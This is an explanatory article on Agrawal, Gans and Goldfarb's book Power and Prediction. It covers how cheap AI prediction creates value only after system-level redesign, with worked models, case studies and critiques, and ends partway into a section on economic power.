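# Power and Prediction: Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb on AI and system-level change

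## What does the book argue, and what did its authors say they had got wrong?

*Power and Prediction: The Disruptive Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard Business Review Press, November 2022) is about how businesses gain from artificial intelligence (AI), and why most had gained little by the time the book appeared. It argues that AI improves individual decisions, but that decisions in an organisation depend on one another, so the largest gains come only when people redesign whole systems of decisions around AI. Such redesign takes years, often decades, and can change who makes the decisions.

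The authors, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, are economists at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, where Agrawal teaches entrepreneurship, Gans strategic management and Goldfarb marketing. All three are research associates of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, and organise its conferences on the economics of AI. They also edited the volume of papers from the September 2017 conference.

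Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb came to the subject through the Creative Destruction Lab, a non-profit programme that Agrawal founded in 2012 to help science-based startups grow, and which the three run together. In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*, recorded two weeks before the book came out, Goldfarb said that in its first year the Lab took in a company that proposed to discover drugs with AI, which he thought at the time was crazy. A few more AI startups followed, then many, and the three, who had spent their careers on the economics of the internet, decided to study AI. The Lab gave them an early view of the technology, but they saw it alongside the people who were selling it.

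### Cheap prediction and what it leaves to people

In their first book on the subject, *Prediction Machines* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb ask what AI makes cheaper, as economists ask of any technology, and answer that it is prediction. In a lecture for the Canada School of Public Service's *Artificial Intelligence Is Here Series* (2022), Goldfarb defined prediction as using information one has to generate information one does not have. This includes prediction in the everyday sense, such as a bank estimating whether a borrower will repay. It also includes a doctor inferring from symptoms which disease a patient already has, and software identifying a person from their face.

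The argument is modelled on the computer, which made arithmetic cheap. As Agrawal recounts in McKinsey Quarterly's *The economics of artificial intelligence*, people first did more of the arithmetic they were already doing, and then began to treat other problems as arithmetic. Photography, for example, relied on chemistry until digital cameras turned it into calculation. Film then lost value, while the hardware and software of digital cameras gained it. Agrawal expects cheap prediction to have similar effects. It will lower the value of human prediction, which it can replace, and raise the value of its complements, the things people use together with it, which are data, judgment and the ability to act. One startup at the Lab built an accurate forecast of demand for yogurt, but Agrawal comments that the forecast is worth nothing unless a grocer uses it to decide how much yogurt to buy.

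Judgment here means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth, as distinct from how likely it is. Goldfarb illustrates it with the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can save only one of two drowning people. It predicts a 45 per cent chance of survival for a man and 11 per cent for a girl, and saves the man. The man thinks the robot chose wrongly. He is right only if the girl's life counts for more than four times as much as his (45 divided by 11 is about 4.1), and more accurate predictions could not settle whether it does.

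*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) formally defines the distinction between prediction and judgment. A decision-maker chooses an action *x*, and the payoff *u(x, θ)* depends on the action and on an uncertain state of the world, *θ*. A prediction is a signal that reduces uncertainty about the state. The authors assume that a person has to work out the payoff function, which takes time and effort, and they call that work judgment. Standard decision theory treats the function as already known.

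Their own example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose, with invented figures, that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $100, refusing a legitimate one costs it $10 in annoyance and lost business, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of fraud is *p*, approving has an expected cost of 100*p* dollars and refusing has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*) dollars. These are equal when *p* is 10/110, or about 9 per cent, so the bank should approve the payment below that probability and refuse it above.

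| Probability of fraud | Cost of refusing a good customer | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $5.00 | $9.50 | Approve |
| 12% | $10 | $12.00 | $8.80 | Refuse |
| 12% | $40 | $12.00 | $35.20 | Approve |

The second and third rows have the same prediction but opposite decisions, because the bank judges that offending the customer in the third row would do it more harm.

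The same figures can be used to calculate the value of better prediction. Suppose 50 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent. A bank that cannot tell which ones does best to approve them all, and loses $5,000. If a model sorts the payments into a group of 900 with 9 frauds and a group of 100 with 41, the bank can approve the first group, losing $900, and refuse the second, losing $590 on its 59 legitimate customers. Its total loss falls to $1,490, and it has not had to change anything else. But a bank that had not worked out that an approved fraud costs it $100 and a refused legitimate customer $10 would not know which group to refuse. In this sense, cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues add a condition, which is that the two are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult.

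Once a machine supplies the probability, the person who judges how bad each mistake would be no longer has to be the person who used to estimate the risk. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *From prediction to transformation*, infer that where predictions are extremely accurate, decision rights will move to wherever judgment is still needed. The "power" in the book's title comes from this shift.

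Many psychologists would doubt that prediction and judgment can be cleanly separated, as Katsomitros points out in *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, because people interpret any prediction through their own biases. Agrawal replies that separating the two forces people to be explicit about objectives they could previously leave muddled. That is a fair answer about what organisations ought to do, but it does not show that judgment will stay with people. In Agrawal's own account of self-driving cars, the machine predicts what a good human driver would do next, which already reflects the driver's judgment about what matters on the road. With enough examples, then, a machine can predict some judgments too. Goldfarb later accepted this in the podcast *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, but argued that people still matter because goals, values and organisational politics are often unstable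 and hard to write down.

### The correction

In the preface to *Power and Prediction*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write, "We were wrong." In the longer extract that Wladawsky-Berger (2022) reproduces, they say they had believed their first book was all they needed to write on the economics of AI. They now thought it had covered only point solutions, meaning uses of AI that improve one existing decision and need no other change. They had "underestimated the economics of building the new systems" that AI has to fit into. The admission is narrower than "We were wrong" suggests, because they withdraw the expectation of quick results that they had drawn from the 2018 framework but still call the framework useful. A reviewer for the IET, a British engineering institution, thought they were perhaps being too hard on themselves.

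Goldfarb told the Technology Policy Institute that in 2018 he, Agrawal and Gans believed AI was about to transform industries, because machines could already translate languages and label pictures. When little had changed after a couple of years, they supposed that businesses were not yet digital enough. Then the pandemic pushed everything online, but the transformation still did not happen. In *Power and prediction*, a University of Toronto interview about the book, he says they were disappointed by 2021. A handful of companies such as Google and Amazon had changed, but most of the businesses they dealt with had found only incremental uses for AI that did not affect profits.

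They considered two explanations for the delay. AI might be less important than they had thought, or it might be as important as steam, electricity or computing, but held back because nobody had yet rebuilt the systems around it. They chose the second, and used the name "the Between Times" for the period after AI's power had been demonstrated and before it was widely adopted.

Poor results alone could not show whether the surrounding system was holding AI back or AI was only a moderately better kind of statistics. *AI's calm before the storm*, a newspaper article by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb from November 2022, put the share of businesses using AI at about 11 per cent, although most large businesses had spent meaningful sums on trying. The few that succeeded were mostly replacing older and cruder forms of predictive analytics. Both explanations predict this pattern. If the surrounding system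 holds AI back, these firms would do better because they already had procedures for acting on a prediction. If AI is only moderately better statistics, it would also do best where firms already used statistics. The authors' confidence in the system explanation therefore rests heavily on the comparison with electricity and computing.

Agrawal described the mistake in economic terms, telling Katsomitros, "We had focused on the supply side and we underappreciated demand." The first book dealt with what happens when prediction becomes cheap and plentiful, but much less with whether a given firm could use more of it.

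They learned this from Verafin, a company that sells software for detecting fraud and money laundering. By their own account, the three authors were among the experts who had expected Canada's first AI "unicorn", a startup worth more than $1 billion, to come from Toronto, Montreal or Edmonton, where the leading researchers worked. It came from St John's, Newfoundland, where Verafin is based. Nasdaq (2020) agreed to pay US$2.75 billion in cash for Verafin, about 19.5 times the revenue the company expected for 2021. Verafin was already in the business of prediction when the recent advances in AI arrived. It built them into a product that its customers knew how to use, because a bank responds to a better fraud warning in the same way as it did to a worse one. The authors write in the preface that, with hindsight, they would have spent less time ranking places by their skill in machine learning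 and more time looking for firms with large teams of data scientists already working on prediction problems.

Verafin is good evidence that having willing and able customers matters more than being near the research frontier. It is weaker evidence about the value of AI itself. The company was founded in 2003, before the current wave of AI, and Nasdaq was buying machine learning as one part of a cloud platform that also had more than 2,000 client institutions, data shared among them and tools for investigators.

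By contrast, Air Canada developed an AI system to forecast demand for freight, so that fewer planes would fly with empty holds, but could not use the forecasts until it had trained its workers to pack the planes differently. One round of retraining is manageable, but in other firms, Agrawal and colleagues write, the change would mean expanding some divisions and closing others, and it takes time even to find out whether the benefit justifies the cost.

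The other case comes from the first book, *Prediction Machines*, which contained a thought experiment about Amazon. The authors found the site's recommendations about 5 per cent accurate, meaning that they bought one in every twenty items it suggested. If that accuracy rose far enough, Amazon would do better to send people goods before they ordered, letting them keep what they liked and return the rest. It would win sales that might have gone to competitors, and some undecided customers would keep an item because it had already arrived. The idea was not wholly fanciful, since a patent for "anticipatory package shipping" dates from 2013, but Goldfarb stressed in his lecture for the Canada School of Public Service that he had no idea whether Amazon would ever do it.

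In the first version of the example, everything depends on the accuracy of the prediction. *Power and Prediction* revisits the example and identifies the obstacle as returns, which Amazon would have to handle far more cheaply than it does now. If, for example, Amazon earned $10 on each extra item a customer kept and lost $10 on each item sent back, shipping first would pay only if customers kept more than half of what arrived. If a redesigned returns system cut the cost of a return to $2.50, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. At the existing accuracy of 5 per cent, a return would have to cost less than about 53 cents. The accuracy needed therefore depends on trucks, warehouses and collection rounds, and a company that worked only on its algorithm could wait a very long time for a transformation that cheaper parcel collection would have brought sooner.

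### An objection that the sequel leaves standing

The authors corrected their forecast but kept their premise that present-day AI is prediction. Laurence Kotlikoff, an economist at Boston University, had already attacked that premise in *Does Prediction Machines Predict Our AI Future?* (2019). He objected to the first book's statement that current AI provides tools for "prediction and little else", and complained that the authors never clearly define AI, so nobody can check the claim. He also offered counterexamples. Older navigation software calculated the shortest of a finite number of routes without forecasting anything. Automated checkouts record purchases exactly. In China's large cities, people pay for almost everything by phone, which leaves a record of each street vendor's takings and makes it hard to escape tax. Kotlikoff thought this last change far more important to the world economy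 than driverless vehicles.

Kotlikoff and the authors disagree partly because they define AI differently. Kotlikoff defines it as tools for calculating and for storing and using calculations, which covers nearly all computing. The authors mean machine learning, and they wrote explicitly in a 2019 paper that the rule-based AI of the 1960s and 1970s was not a prediction technology. Kotlikoff allowed that they might well be right about new work in the field, and he recommended the book. But the authors define prediction so broadly that their claim is hard to refute. If prediction is any use of known information to generate new information, then the old navigation software was also predicting, because its user did not know the shortest route beforehand. The definition is also easy to extend. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024), Agrawal counted ChatGPT as prediction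 because it predicts the next word.

The sequel does not answer this objection. Goldfarb's 2022 slides on *Power and Prediction* still list "Today's AI is prediction technology" as the first key point. The sequel does better explain why Kotlikoff's Chinese example matters so much, since phone payment changed how vendors, banks and tax offices deal with one another all at once. That change to a whole system needed no advance in prediction. A manager who follows the book's advice to begin by asking what could be better predicted would have no particular reason to think of it.

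## What separates a point solution, an application solution and a system solution?

*Power and Prediction* classifies uses of AI by how much else has to change before they create value. A point solution improves an existing decision or procedure without changing anything else. The authors thought their first book had covered only this kind. An application solution makes a new decision or procedure possible, also without other changes. A system solution creates value only if other, connected decisions change too. Gans gave much the same definitions in an interview for IESE Business School's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), and listed forecasting, fraud detection and translation among the uses that don't change the surrounding system.

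Translation software is a point solution for an exporter that uses it to replace its human translator, because the exporter was already translating its letters. It is an application solution for a small shop that uses it to start answering customers in languages nobody on its staff can read. Both businesses can adopt the software without changing anything else.

The book's test for a system solution is whether the prediction would create value if nothing else changed. Gans told IESE Business School that in many cases, possibly most, companies have to change related activities to get the "full benefits" of better prediction. A prediction may therefore create some value on its own and far more after a redesign. The labels describe how an organisation uses an AI, so the same algorithm can be a point solution in one organisation and part of a system solution in another.

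### One heart-attack predictor, two uses

In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb discuss an AI that Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer built from the records of 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital. It estimates how likely a patient is to be having a heart attack, using only what doctors know when they decide whether to test. It predicted substantially better than the doctors, who had ordered invasive tests for people at low risk and failed to test many people at high risk.

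If the hospital ran the same number of tests but gave them to the patients with the highest predicted risk, patients would do better. This is a point solution because doctors would be making the same decision as before with a better estimate of risk.

Getting more out of the predictor is harder, because the hospital has two tests. In cardiac catheterisation, which costs about $28,000, a cardiologist passes an instrument into the coronary arteries and can clear a blockage during the same procedure. A stress test costs about $4,000 and is less invasive, but it is less accurate, and a patient with a positive result still needs catheterisation. Stress tests are most useful when a doctor is very unsure. With better predictions, doctors are very unsure about fewer patients, so the hospital should use the stress test less.

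Doctors choose the test for each patient, while administrators choose which tests the hospital offers, and the two groups may weigh the tests' drawbacks differently. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with rough figures in which an unneeded stress test, compared with an unneeded catheterisation, matters more to administrators than to doctors.

| Predicted risk of heart attack | Doctor's best choice | Administrator's best choice |
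|---|---|---|
| 1% | Send home | Send home |
| 15% | Stress test | Stress test |
| 50% | Stress test | Catheterisation |
| 99% | Catheterisation | Catheterisation |

The same figures imply that the two disagree about skipping the stress test when a patient's risk is between roughly 19 and 62 per cent. They agree at present because they treat the typical patient as having a 15 per cent risk. An AI that sorted patients into a group with almost no risk and a group with a 50 per cent risk would make them disagree about the second group.

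In theory, the administrator can end the conflict by withdrawing the stress test, since the doctor would then choose catheterisation over sending the patient home. But Agrawal and colleagues expect that in practice doctors would resist, regulators might step in, and the hospital might first need new billing procedures or different protection against lawsuits. An administrator who foresaw these obstacles might turn down an AI that would have helped patients. The figures were chosen for illustration, so the example shows that such a conflict is possible but not how often hospitals would face it.

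A system solution would be a much larger change, such as moving the diagnosis out of the hospital. If an ambulance crew or a family doctor could get an equally good estimate, low-risk patients could stay at home and high-risk patients could go straight to a centre that performs catheterisation. But somebody outside the hospital would need the authority to rule out a heart attack, insurers would have to pay for a diagnosis made elsewhere, and emergency departments would have to plan for different patients. If none of this changed, the crew would still take everyone to the emergency department, and the early estimate would make little difference. The study also did not test whether the estimate would be as good outside the hospital, since Mullainathan and Obermeyer's AI relied on information that doctors had gathered inside it.

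### Why rules make systems hard to change

A rule is a choice fixed in advance, without the information available at the moment of action. It saves people from thinking the matter through each time and makes their behaviour reliable, so other people can plan around it, often by making rules of their own. In *AI could fundamentally change the way systems are built...if we let it*, an excerpt from the book, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans call rules the "glue" that holds a system together.

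Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give the example of network television, which used to set aside eight minutes of every half hour for advertising. Writers therefore made every episode 22 or 44 minutes long, with natural pauses for the commercials. An AI that predicted which advertisement each viewer would like would be of limited use to such a network. Everyone watches the same broadcast, so the network could only choose the advertisement that appealed to the most viewers. The same prediction is far more useful to YouTube, which can show each person different videos and advertisements.

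The excerpt's main example is the age-based school curriculum. In Ontario, almost all children born in 2009 started first grade in 2015 and high school in 2023. Schools cannot be sure what level each child has reached, so they use age as a substitute. Other arrangements have developed around this rule. Teachers train to handle a limited range of ability, often in a single grade, and schools offer modest extra help to pupils who fall behind. Alternative schools and work-study programmes take some of the teenagers who do not fit.

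Suppose an AI can predict the best next lesson for each pupil. It would help somewhat in the existing system, because quick pupils could move on before they got bored and slower ones could get more practice. But quick pupils who finished the year's curriculum early would have to stop, or carry on with little help from a teacher trained for their current grade. The gap between fast and slow learners would widen every year, so the problem would be worst in the later grades.

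Agrawal and colleagues imagine a school in which children stay with their own age group for their physical and social development, while their tutors and teachers change depending on what each child is learning. Some teachers would spend all their time helping struggling readers, and others would coach pupils for mathematics competitions. The same AI would achieve much more in such a school. The authors conclude that the age-based rule is the main obstacle to personalised education, and that building the prediction model is the easier part.

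This is a thought experiment without results from a real school, and the authors do not say what the extra tutors would cost. Besides managing uncertainty about a child's level, age-based teaching has other benefits, such as simpler timetables and results that are easier to compare. Better predictions would not remove those reasons for keeping it. The authors partly accept this, since their imagined school still groups children by age for social reasons.

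*Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) makes the same argument about business more formally. In its model, following a rule means always taking the same action, and making a decision means choosing an action to suit the predicted circumstances. Better prediction makes decisions more attractive relative to rules. But organisations that follow rules have usually found ways to limit the harm when a rule turns out wrong, as schools do with extra help, and those protections reduce what they would gain by giving up the rule.

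### A model with two decisions

A decision that varies with a prediction is harder for other people to plan around than a rule. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) model this problem in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, using the example of a retailer where one person decides what to recommend to a customer and another decides what to stock. The recommendation is the focal decision, and earns the firm α if it is correct. Stocking is the supporting decision, and earns γ if it is aligned with the recommendation, meaning the recommended item is in stock.

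In some firms these rewards are separate. In others the firm earns a single reward, β, only if both decisions are right, and β is larger than α + γ. Modularity, *m*, measures how separate the rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm's return is *m* times the separate rewards plus (1 − *m*) times the joint reward.

Without AI, nobody knows what a particular customer wants, so the first person always recommends the most popular item. This recommendation is correct with probability ρ. The second person can count on it and stocks that item, so the two decisions are always aligned even though the recommendation is often wrong.

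With AI, the first person always knows the correct recommendation. But the second person cannot see it, and there are so many possible items that a guess would almost never be right. The second person's best option is to keep stocking the popular item, which now matches the recommendation only with probability ρ, so the two decisions are less aligned even though the recommendation has improved.

In the third possibility, the first person sends the second a message, at a cost of *c*, whenever the AI picks something other than the popular item, which happens with probability 1 − ρ. Both decisions are then always right. Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI makes such messages feasible, because people can communicate a machine's prediction in a way that they cannot communicate their own predictions.

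The table gives the formulas for the three payoffs and their values when β = 10, ρ = 0.25 and *c* = 1, numbers chosen only for illustration.

| | Payoff | Modular firm (*m* = 1), α = 4, γ = 2 | Non-modular firm (*m* = 0) | Modular firm (*m* = 1), α = 2, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | *m*(ρα + γ) + (1 − *m*)ρβ | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| AI alone | *m*(α + ργ) + (1 − *m*)ρβ | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| AI and communication | *m*(α + γ) + (1 − *m*)β − (1 − ρ)*c* | 5.25 | 9.25 | 5.25 |

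AI alone is worth *m*(1 − ρ)(α − γ), the second payoff minus the first. It therefore helps a modular firm only if a correct recommendation matters more than having the recommended item in stock (α > γ). This is true in the first column of figures, where AI alone raises the firm's return from 3 to 4.5. In the last column, the values of α and γ are swapped. AI alone would cut the return from 4.5 to 3, so the firm would not adopt it.

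The non-modular firm gains nothing from AI alone, because it earns money only when both decisions are right, and that still happens only when the popular item is the correct one. With communication, its return rises from 2.5 to 9.25.

These results help explain how a company could try AI, see no benefit and draw the wrong conclusion. A trial that changed only the recommendations would produce no gain in the non-modular firm and a loss in the last column, although AI with communication would raise returns in both cases. But the firm in the first column can earn more at every step by adopting AI (4.5), then adding messages (5.25), and then connecting its decisions more tightly (9.25). If it connected its decisions before adding messages, its return would fall to 2.5.

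The gain from redesign depends heavily on the value assumed for β, which the model does not explain. If β were 6.5 instead of 10, the non-modular firm with AI and communication would earn 5.75, only slightly more than the 5.25 that a modular firm earns with the same technology. In the model, redesign therefore brings large gains only where doing two things well together is worth much more than doing each well separately.

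### Does AI suit modular firms?

The model is a response to Timothy Bresnahan, a Stanford economist who has long studied how businesses adopt information technology. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), he observed that firms were already using AI on a large scale to match consumers with products and run user interfaces, and that AI had its largest effects in a narrow range of industries. According to Agrawal and colleagues, he thinks AI will spread mainly among organisations that are already modular, and that others might adopt it only if they first become modular.

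Bresnahan's main example is Amazon, which can change its recommendation engine without changing much else in its online store. A customer may buy a second-best item simply because it is in stock and convenient to order, so Amazon's inventory keeps its value even when the recommendation is imperfect. A bad recommendation also does little harm, since the customer can ignore it.

For AI alone, the model supports Bresnahan and can even produce the redesign he predicts. With the first column's figures but ρ raised to 0.4, a firm without AI earns more if it is non-modular, 4 against 3.6. With AI alone it earns more if it is modular, 4.8 against 4, so adopting AI gives it a reason to separate its decisions. Once communication is also possible, the non-modular firm earns more, 9.4 against 5.4.

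Agrawal and colleagues cite Stitch Fix, which sends customers clothes chosen for them, as an example of a non-modular firm using AI. The company gains nothing from buying and shipping an item that the customer returns, so its recommendations, stock and shipping have to work together. The Book of the Month Club, launched in 1926, also combined recommending with shipping, but it didn't need AI because it sent every subscriber the same book. In the model's terms, its ρ was high. These examples illustrate the mechanism, but the paper offers no data showing that Stitch Fix earns more by working this way.

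An earlier draft, *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence at the System Level* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2020), shows how much the reversal depends on the model's assumptions. It allowed for many decisions, imperfect predictions and messages that people might misunderstand, and included no extra reward for getting every decision right at once. In that version, communication reduced the harm that AI did to alignment, but close connections between decisions still reduced the benefit of relying on the prediction.

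The draft did find another advantage for connected firms, which gain most from an AI that makes fewer mistakes when it departs from the usual choice, especially if those mistakes are expensive. An AI that only finds more products a customer might like suits Amazon's existing store, but the ship-first idea from *Prediction Machines* would require one that rarely picks unwanted items. How much a firm should reorganise may therefore depend on which errors the AI reduces as well as on its overall accuracy.

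Bresnahan's later work is closer to the position of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. His *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), where GPT stands for general purpose technology, finds that early uses of AI succeeded where they did not require "Digital Transformation", but that every path to wider use does require it. In a panel discussion published as the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence Aspen 2024* (2025), he called AI use in the American economy "extremely deep and extremely narrow", with impressive commercial applications in a couple of dozen companies. So he agrees with them about where AI worked first and that wider gains need reorganisation. Their model adds a reason why reorganisation might connect decisions more closely, whereas Bresnahan had expected firms to separate them.

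### The journal version and the limits of the model

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) published the model in a journal as *Artificial intelligence adoption and system‐wide change*. The abstract now describes "non-modular" firms as firms whose decisions have more interdependencies, but the stated findings are the same as in 2021. AI makes decisions vary more, reducing interdependence makes AI easier to adopt but sacrifices synergies, and coordination makes AI more attractive where interdependence is high. In *The Business Revolution*, which introduced the journal's special issue, Halaburda, Prince and colleagues (2024) conclude that firms should consider AI task by task where decisions are unrelated, and as a system where decisions need coordinating.

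The 2021 model has only two decisions, and its AI is never wrong. The authors say that relaxing these assumptions would complicate the model without changing its qualitative results, but their 2020 draft suggests that imperfect messages can matter. They also assume that both decision-makers want what is best for the firm. Nobody in the model loses a job or influence when the firm adopts AI, so nobody has a reason to resist. The hospital example partly addresses this, because its doctors and administrators want different things.

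The model also leaves out the time it takes to reorganise. A message costs *c*, but building the communication system is free and instant, and the firm already knows which system it needs. A firm that could earn 9.25 would therefore reorganise at once. Agrawal and colleagues write that building a new organisational structure takes time, citing the economic historian Paul David's work on electrification. Gans told IESE Business School that adoption is "inevitably slow" when so many things have to change. The model explains why AI alone may disappoint, but it does not predict a delay of decades.

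## Why did the book expect slow adoption, and who did it expect to gain power?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use history to judge how long AI adoption might take. They argue that people first put a new technology to isolated uses, which bring modest gains. Larger gains require a new system, which somebody has to invent before anyone can adopt it. The people who do well under the old system must then accept the new one or lose to it.

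Gans told IESE Business School that inventing new systems takes so long because firms do not yet understand AI well enough to see what those systems would be, and because AI's improvements are not yet large enough to make the effort worthwhile. The system may also extend beyond the firm. Wladawsky-Berger summarises an example from a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in which restaurants use AI to forecast demand and waste less food. Their orders then change from week to week, so their suppliers need forecasts too, and the uncertainty passes on to the suppliers' own suppliers.

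The authors themselves had trouble getting a prediction tool accepted during the pandemic. Goldfarb told the Technology Policy Institute that by September 2020 they had settled on the rapid antigen test, which is not AI, as the best way to predict whether a worker was infectious. Canada at first prohibited such tests and then required a health professional to give them. The authors spent about a year working through mostly regulatory barriers. They started with twelve firms, and according to Katsomitros more than 2,000 organisations eventually adopted the programme. Prediction was easier than adoption, but a year is much less than the decades the authors expect for AI.

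### From cheaper power to new factories

The longer estimate comes from the history of electricity. In *A Economia Disruptiva da Inteligência Artificial*, the Brazilian edition of the book, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) begin with Thomas Edison, who demonstrated his light bulb in 1879 and opened a power station in Manhattan a few years later. Twenty years later, only 3 per cent of American homes had electricity, and the share of factories was only slightly higher. It took about two more decades to reach half the population. They call these forty years electricity's own "between times", and imagine three entrepreneurs trying to sell electric power to factories in that period.

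A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long metal shaft. Belts and pulleys carried the motion from the shaft to the machines, and a single shaft could drive hundreds of looms. Condensation, leaking valves and friction wasted 30 to 85 per cent of the power.

The first entrepreneur sells cheaper power. This is a point solution because the factory replaces its steam engine with electricity and changes nothing else. A mill in Columbia, South Carolina, made the change in 1893, when it could buy the cheapest power in the country. Textile and clothing makers also liked electricity because it was cleaner and ran their machines at a steadier speed. But the switch saved only part of the power bill and gave the factory no reason to use more power.

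The second entrepreneur sells machines that each have their own motor, an application solution. Workers can switch on only the machines they need, so the factory pays for less power, and they can carry some tools to the work. But manufacturers had to redesign every drill, saw and press, often with a motor made specially for it.

The third entrepreneur sells a new kind of factory. Under steam, the most valuable space was next to the shaft, so owners crowded their machines into narrow buildings several storeys high. Once each machine had its own motor, it could go anywhere on the floor, so an owner could put up a light, single-storey building and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Agrawal and colleagues argue that Henry Ford could not have created the Model T assembly line with steam power. In their account, electricity had a large effect on productivity statistics only after such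 changes.

AI separates prediction from the rest of a decision, just as electricity separated the use of power from its source. An electricity salesman would have promised lower fuel costs in 1890 and a much more productive factory in 1920. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect the case for AI to change in the same way, from cheaper prediction to better-organised businesses.

They took the history largely from Paul David, a Stanford economic historian. His 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used electrification to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David's comparison held up. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995, and then by more than 2.5 per cent, an increase that Wladawsky-Berger attributes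 to internet technologies and reorganised business processes. David drew the comparison before these gains appeared, so it is more than an explanation fitted to one past technology.

The evidence on factories also supports the book's account of where the gains came from. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that electricity's energy savings mattered less than the extra output that factories got from their capital and labour. It is less clear how much of the delay came from the need to work out a new factory design. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that mains power became cheaper and more reliable, and that limits on immigration made American workers more expensive. Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, quotes David's statement that the electric factory "did not acquire real momentum in the United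 States until after 1914-17", and connects the date with changes in regulation. Electricity then spread fast, and its share of manufacturing horsepower rose from 9 per cent in 1909 to 53 per cent in 1929, according to figures collected by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG).

The book's figures for homes are weaker evidence, because a family could use electric light without reorganising its household. It needed only an affordable connection. If price and quality caused much of electricity's delay, then AI's delay depends partly on how fast AI improves, and electricity's forty years are a poor guide to that.

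### Was AI at the same stage?

To show that businesses were still using AI mostly for isolated purposes, the authors cite a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 companies. Large firms that had adopted AI overwhelmingly stressed automating and improving processes they already had, according to a passage in *Power and Prediction; Disruptive Economics of AI* (2023), a reader's collection of extracts from the book. The authors infer that these were point and application solutions. (More firms use AI now: Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts the share at about 18 per cent at the end of 2025.)

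The other survey, by MIT and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2020, found that about a tenth of firms had gained significant financial benefits from AI. Slides on the book by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) show this result both before and after the history of electricity, which is meant to explain it. But neither survey shows that the firms would have gained more by making larger changes.

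Gans and Goldfarb also differ on whether AI had already transformed an industry. Gans said in November 2023 that it had not completely transformed any. Goldfarb told the University of Toronto that it had already disrupted advertising, where algorithms had replaced much of the charm and fancy dinners and the big technology companies had become the most powerful players. If Goldfarb is right, the Between Times end at different dates in different industries, so a single figure for the whole economy is less informative.

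Gans said only that "system change will come", but Goldfarb gave figures. He thought that if people simply waited, AI might take another 25 to 40 years to appear in the productivity statistics, since the internet had taken about 25 and computing 40. He told the University of Toronto that part of the book's purpose was to cut the delay from 40 years to 10 or even less. Because this was an aim, people could miss it without proving the theory wrong.

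Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb rejected the explanation that AI is less important than they had thought, but they did not say when the delay would end, so slow adoption cannot rule that explanation out. People remember the slow beginnings of steam, electricity, computing and the internet because those technologies succeeded. Someone who studied only those four would conclude that early disappointment is normal, without learning how often technologies that disappoint early never recover. Gans mentioned a possible example when he said that people had got ahead of themselves in trying to push everybody into the metaverse with virtual reality. A better test would compare firms that reorganised around AI with similar firms that only added it to their existing operations. If the authors are right, the firms that reorganised should eventually gain much more.

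### Why AT&T took 89 years to replace its operators

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, took so long to automate its switchboards. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a board. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical replacement in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service covered 32 per cent of its network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and the company replaced its last operators' switchboard in 1978.

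AT&T had strong reasons to automate quickly, and the means to do it. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can form more than a billion pairs. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators made up over half its workforce. It also had capital and expert engineers, and it made its own equipment.

But besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who were having trouble. To replace them, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, accounts and workforce, and teach its customers to dial. Callers in large cities had been asking for an exchange by name, which a dial with only numbers could not handle, so AT&T put letters on the dial to let callers dial the start of the name.

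This strongly supports the idea that changing one task can require changing a whole system, but it is weaker support for blaming the whole delay on reorganisation. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s failed because the machines offered no real savings or better service. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the remaining delay after 1919 to cost, since automatic switching did not pay in small exchanges until the equipment improved or the exchanges grew. They also point out that hybrid corn, vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly and had large effects without much reorganisation. Slow adoption is therefore not a reliable sign that a technology is important.

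### How prediction moves power

*Power and Prediction* uses "power" to mean economic power, which shifts when control of scarce resources passes from one group to another. As electricity spread, the owners of power stations and grids gained economic power, as did manufacturers who could use electricity on a large scale. Makers of belts and pulleys and owners of city-centre factories lost it.

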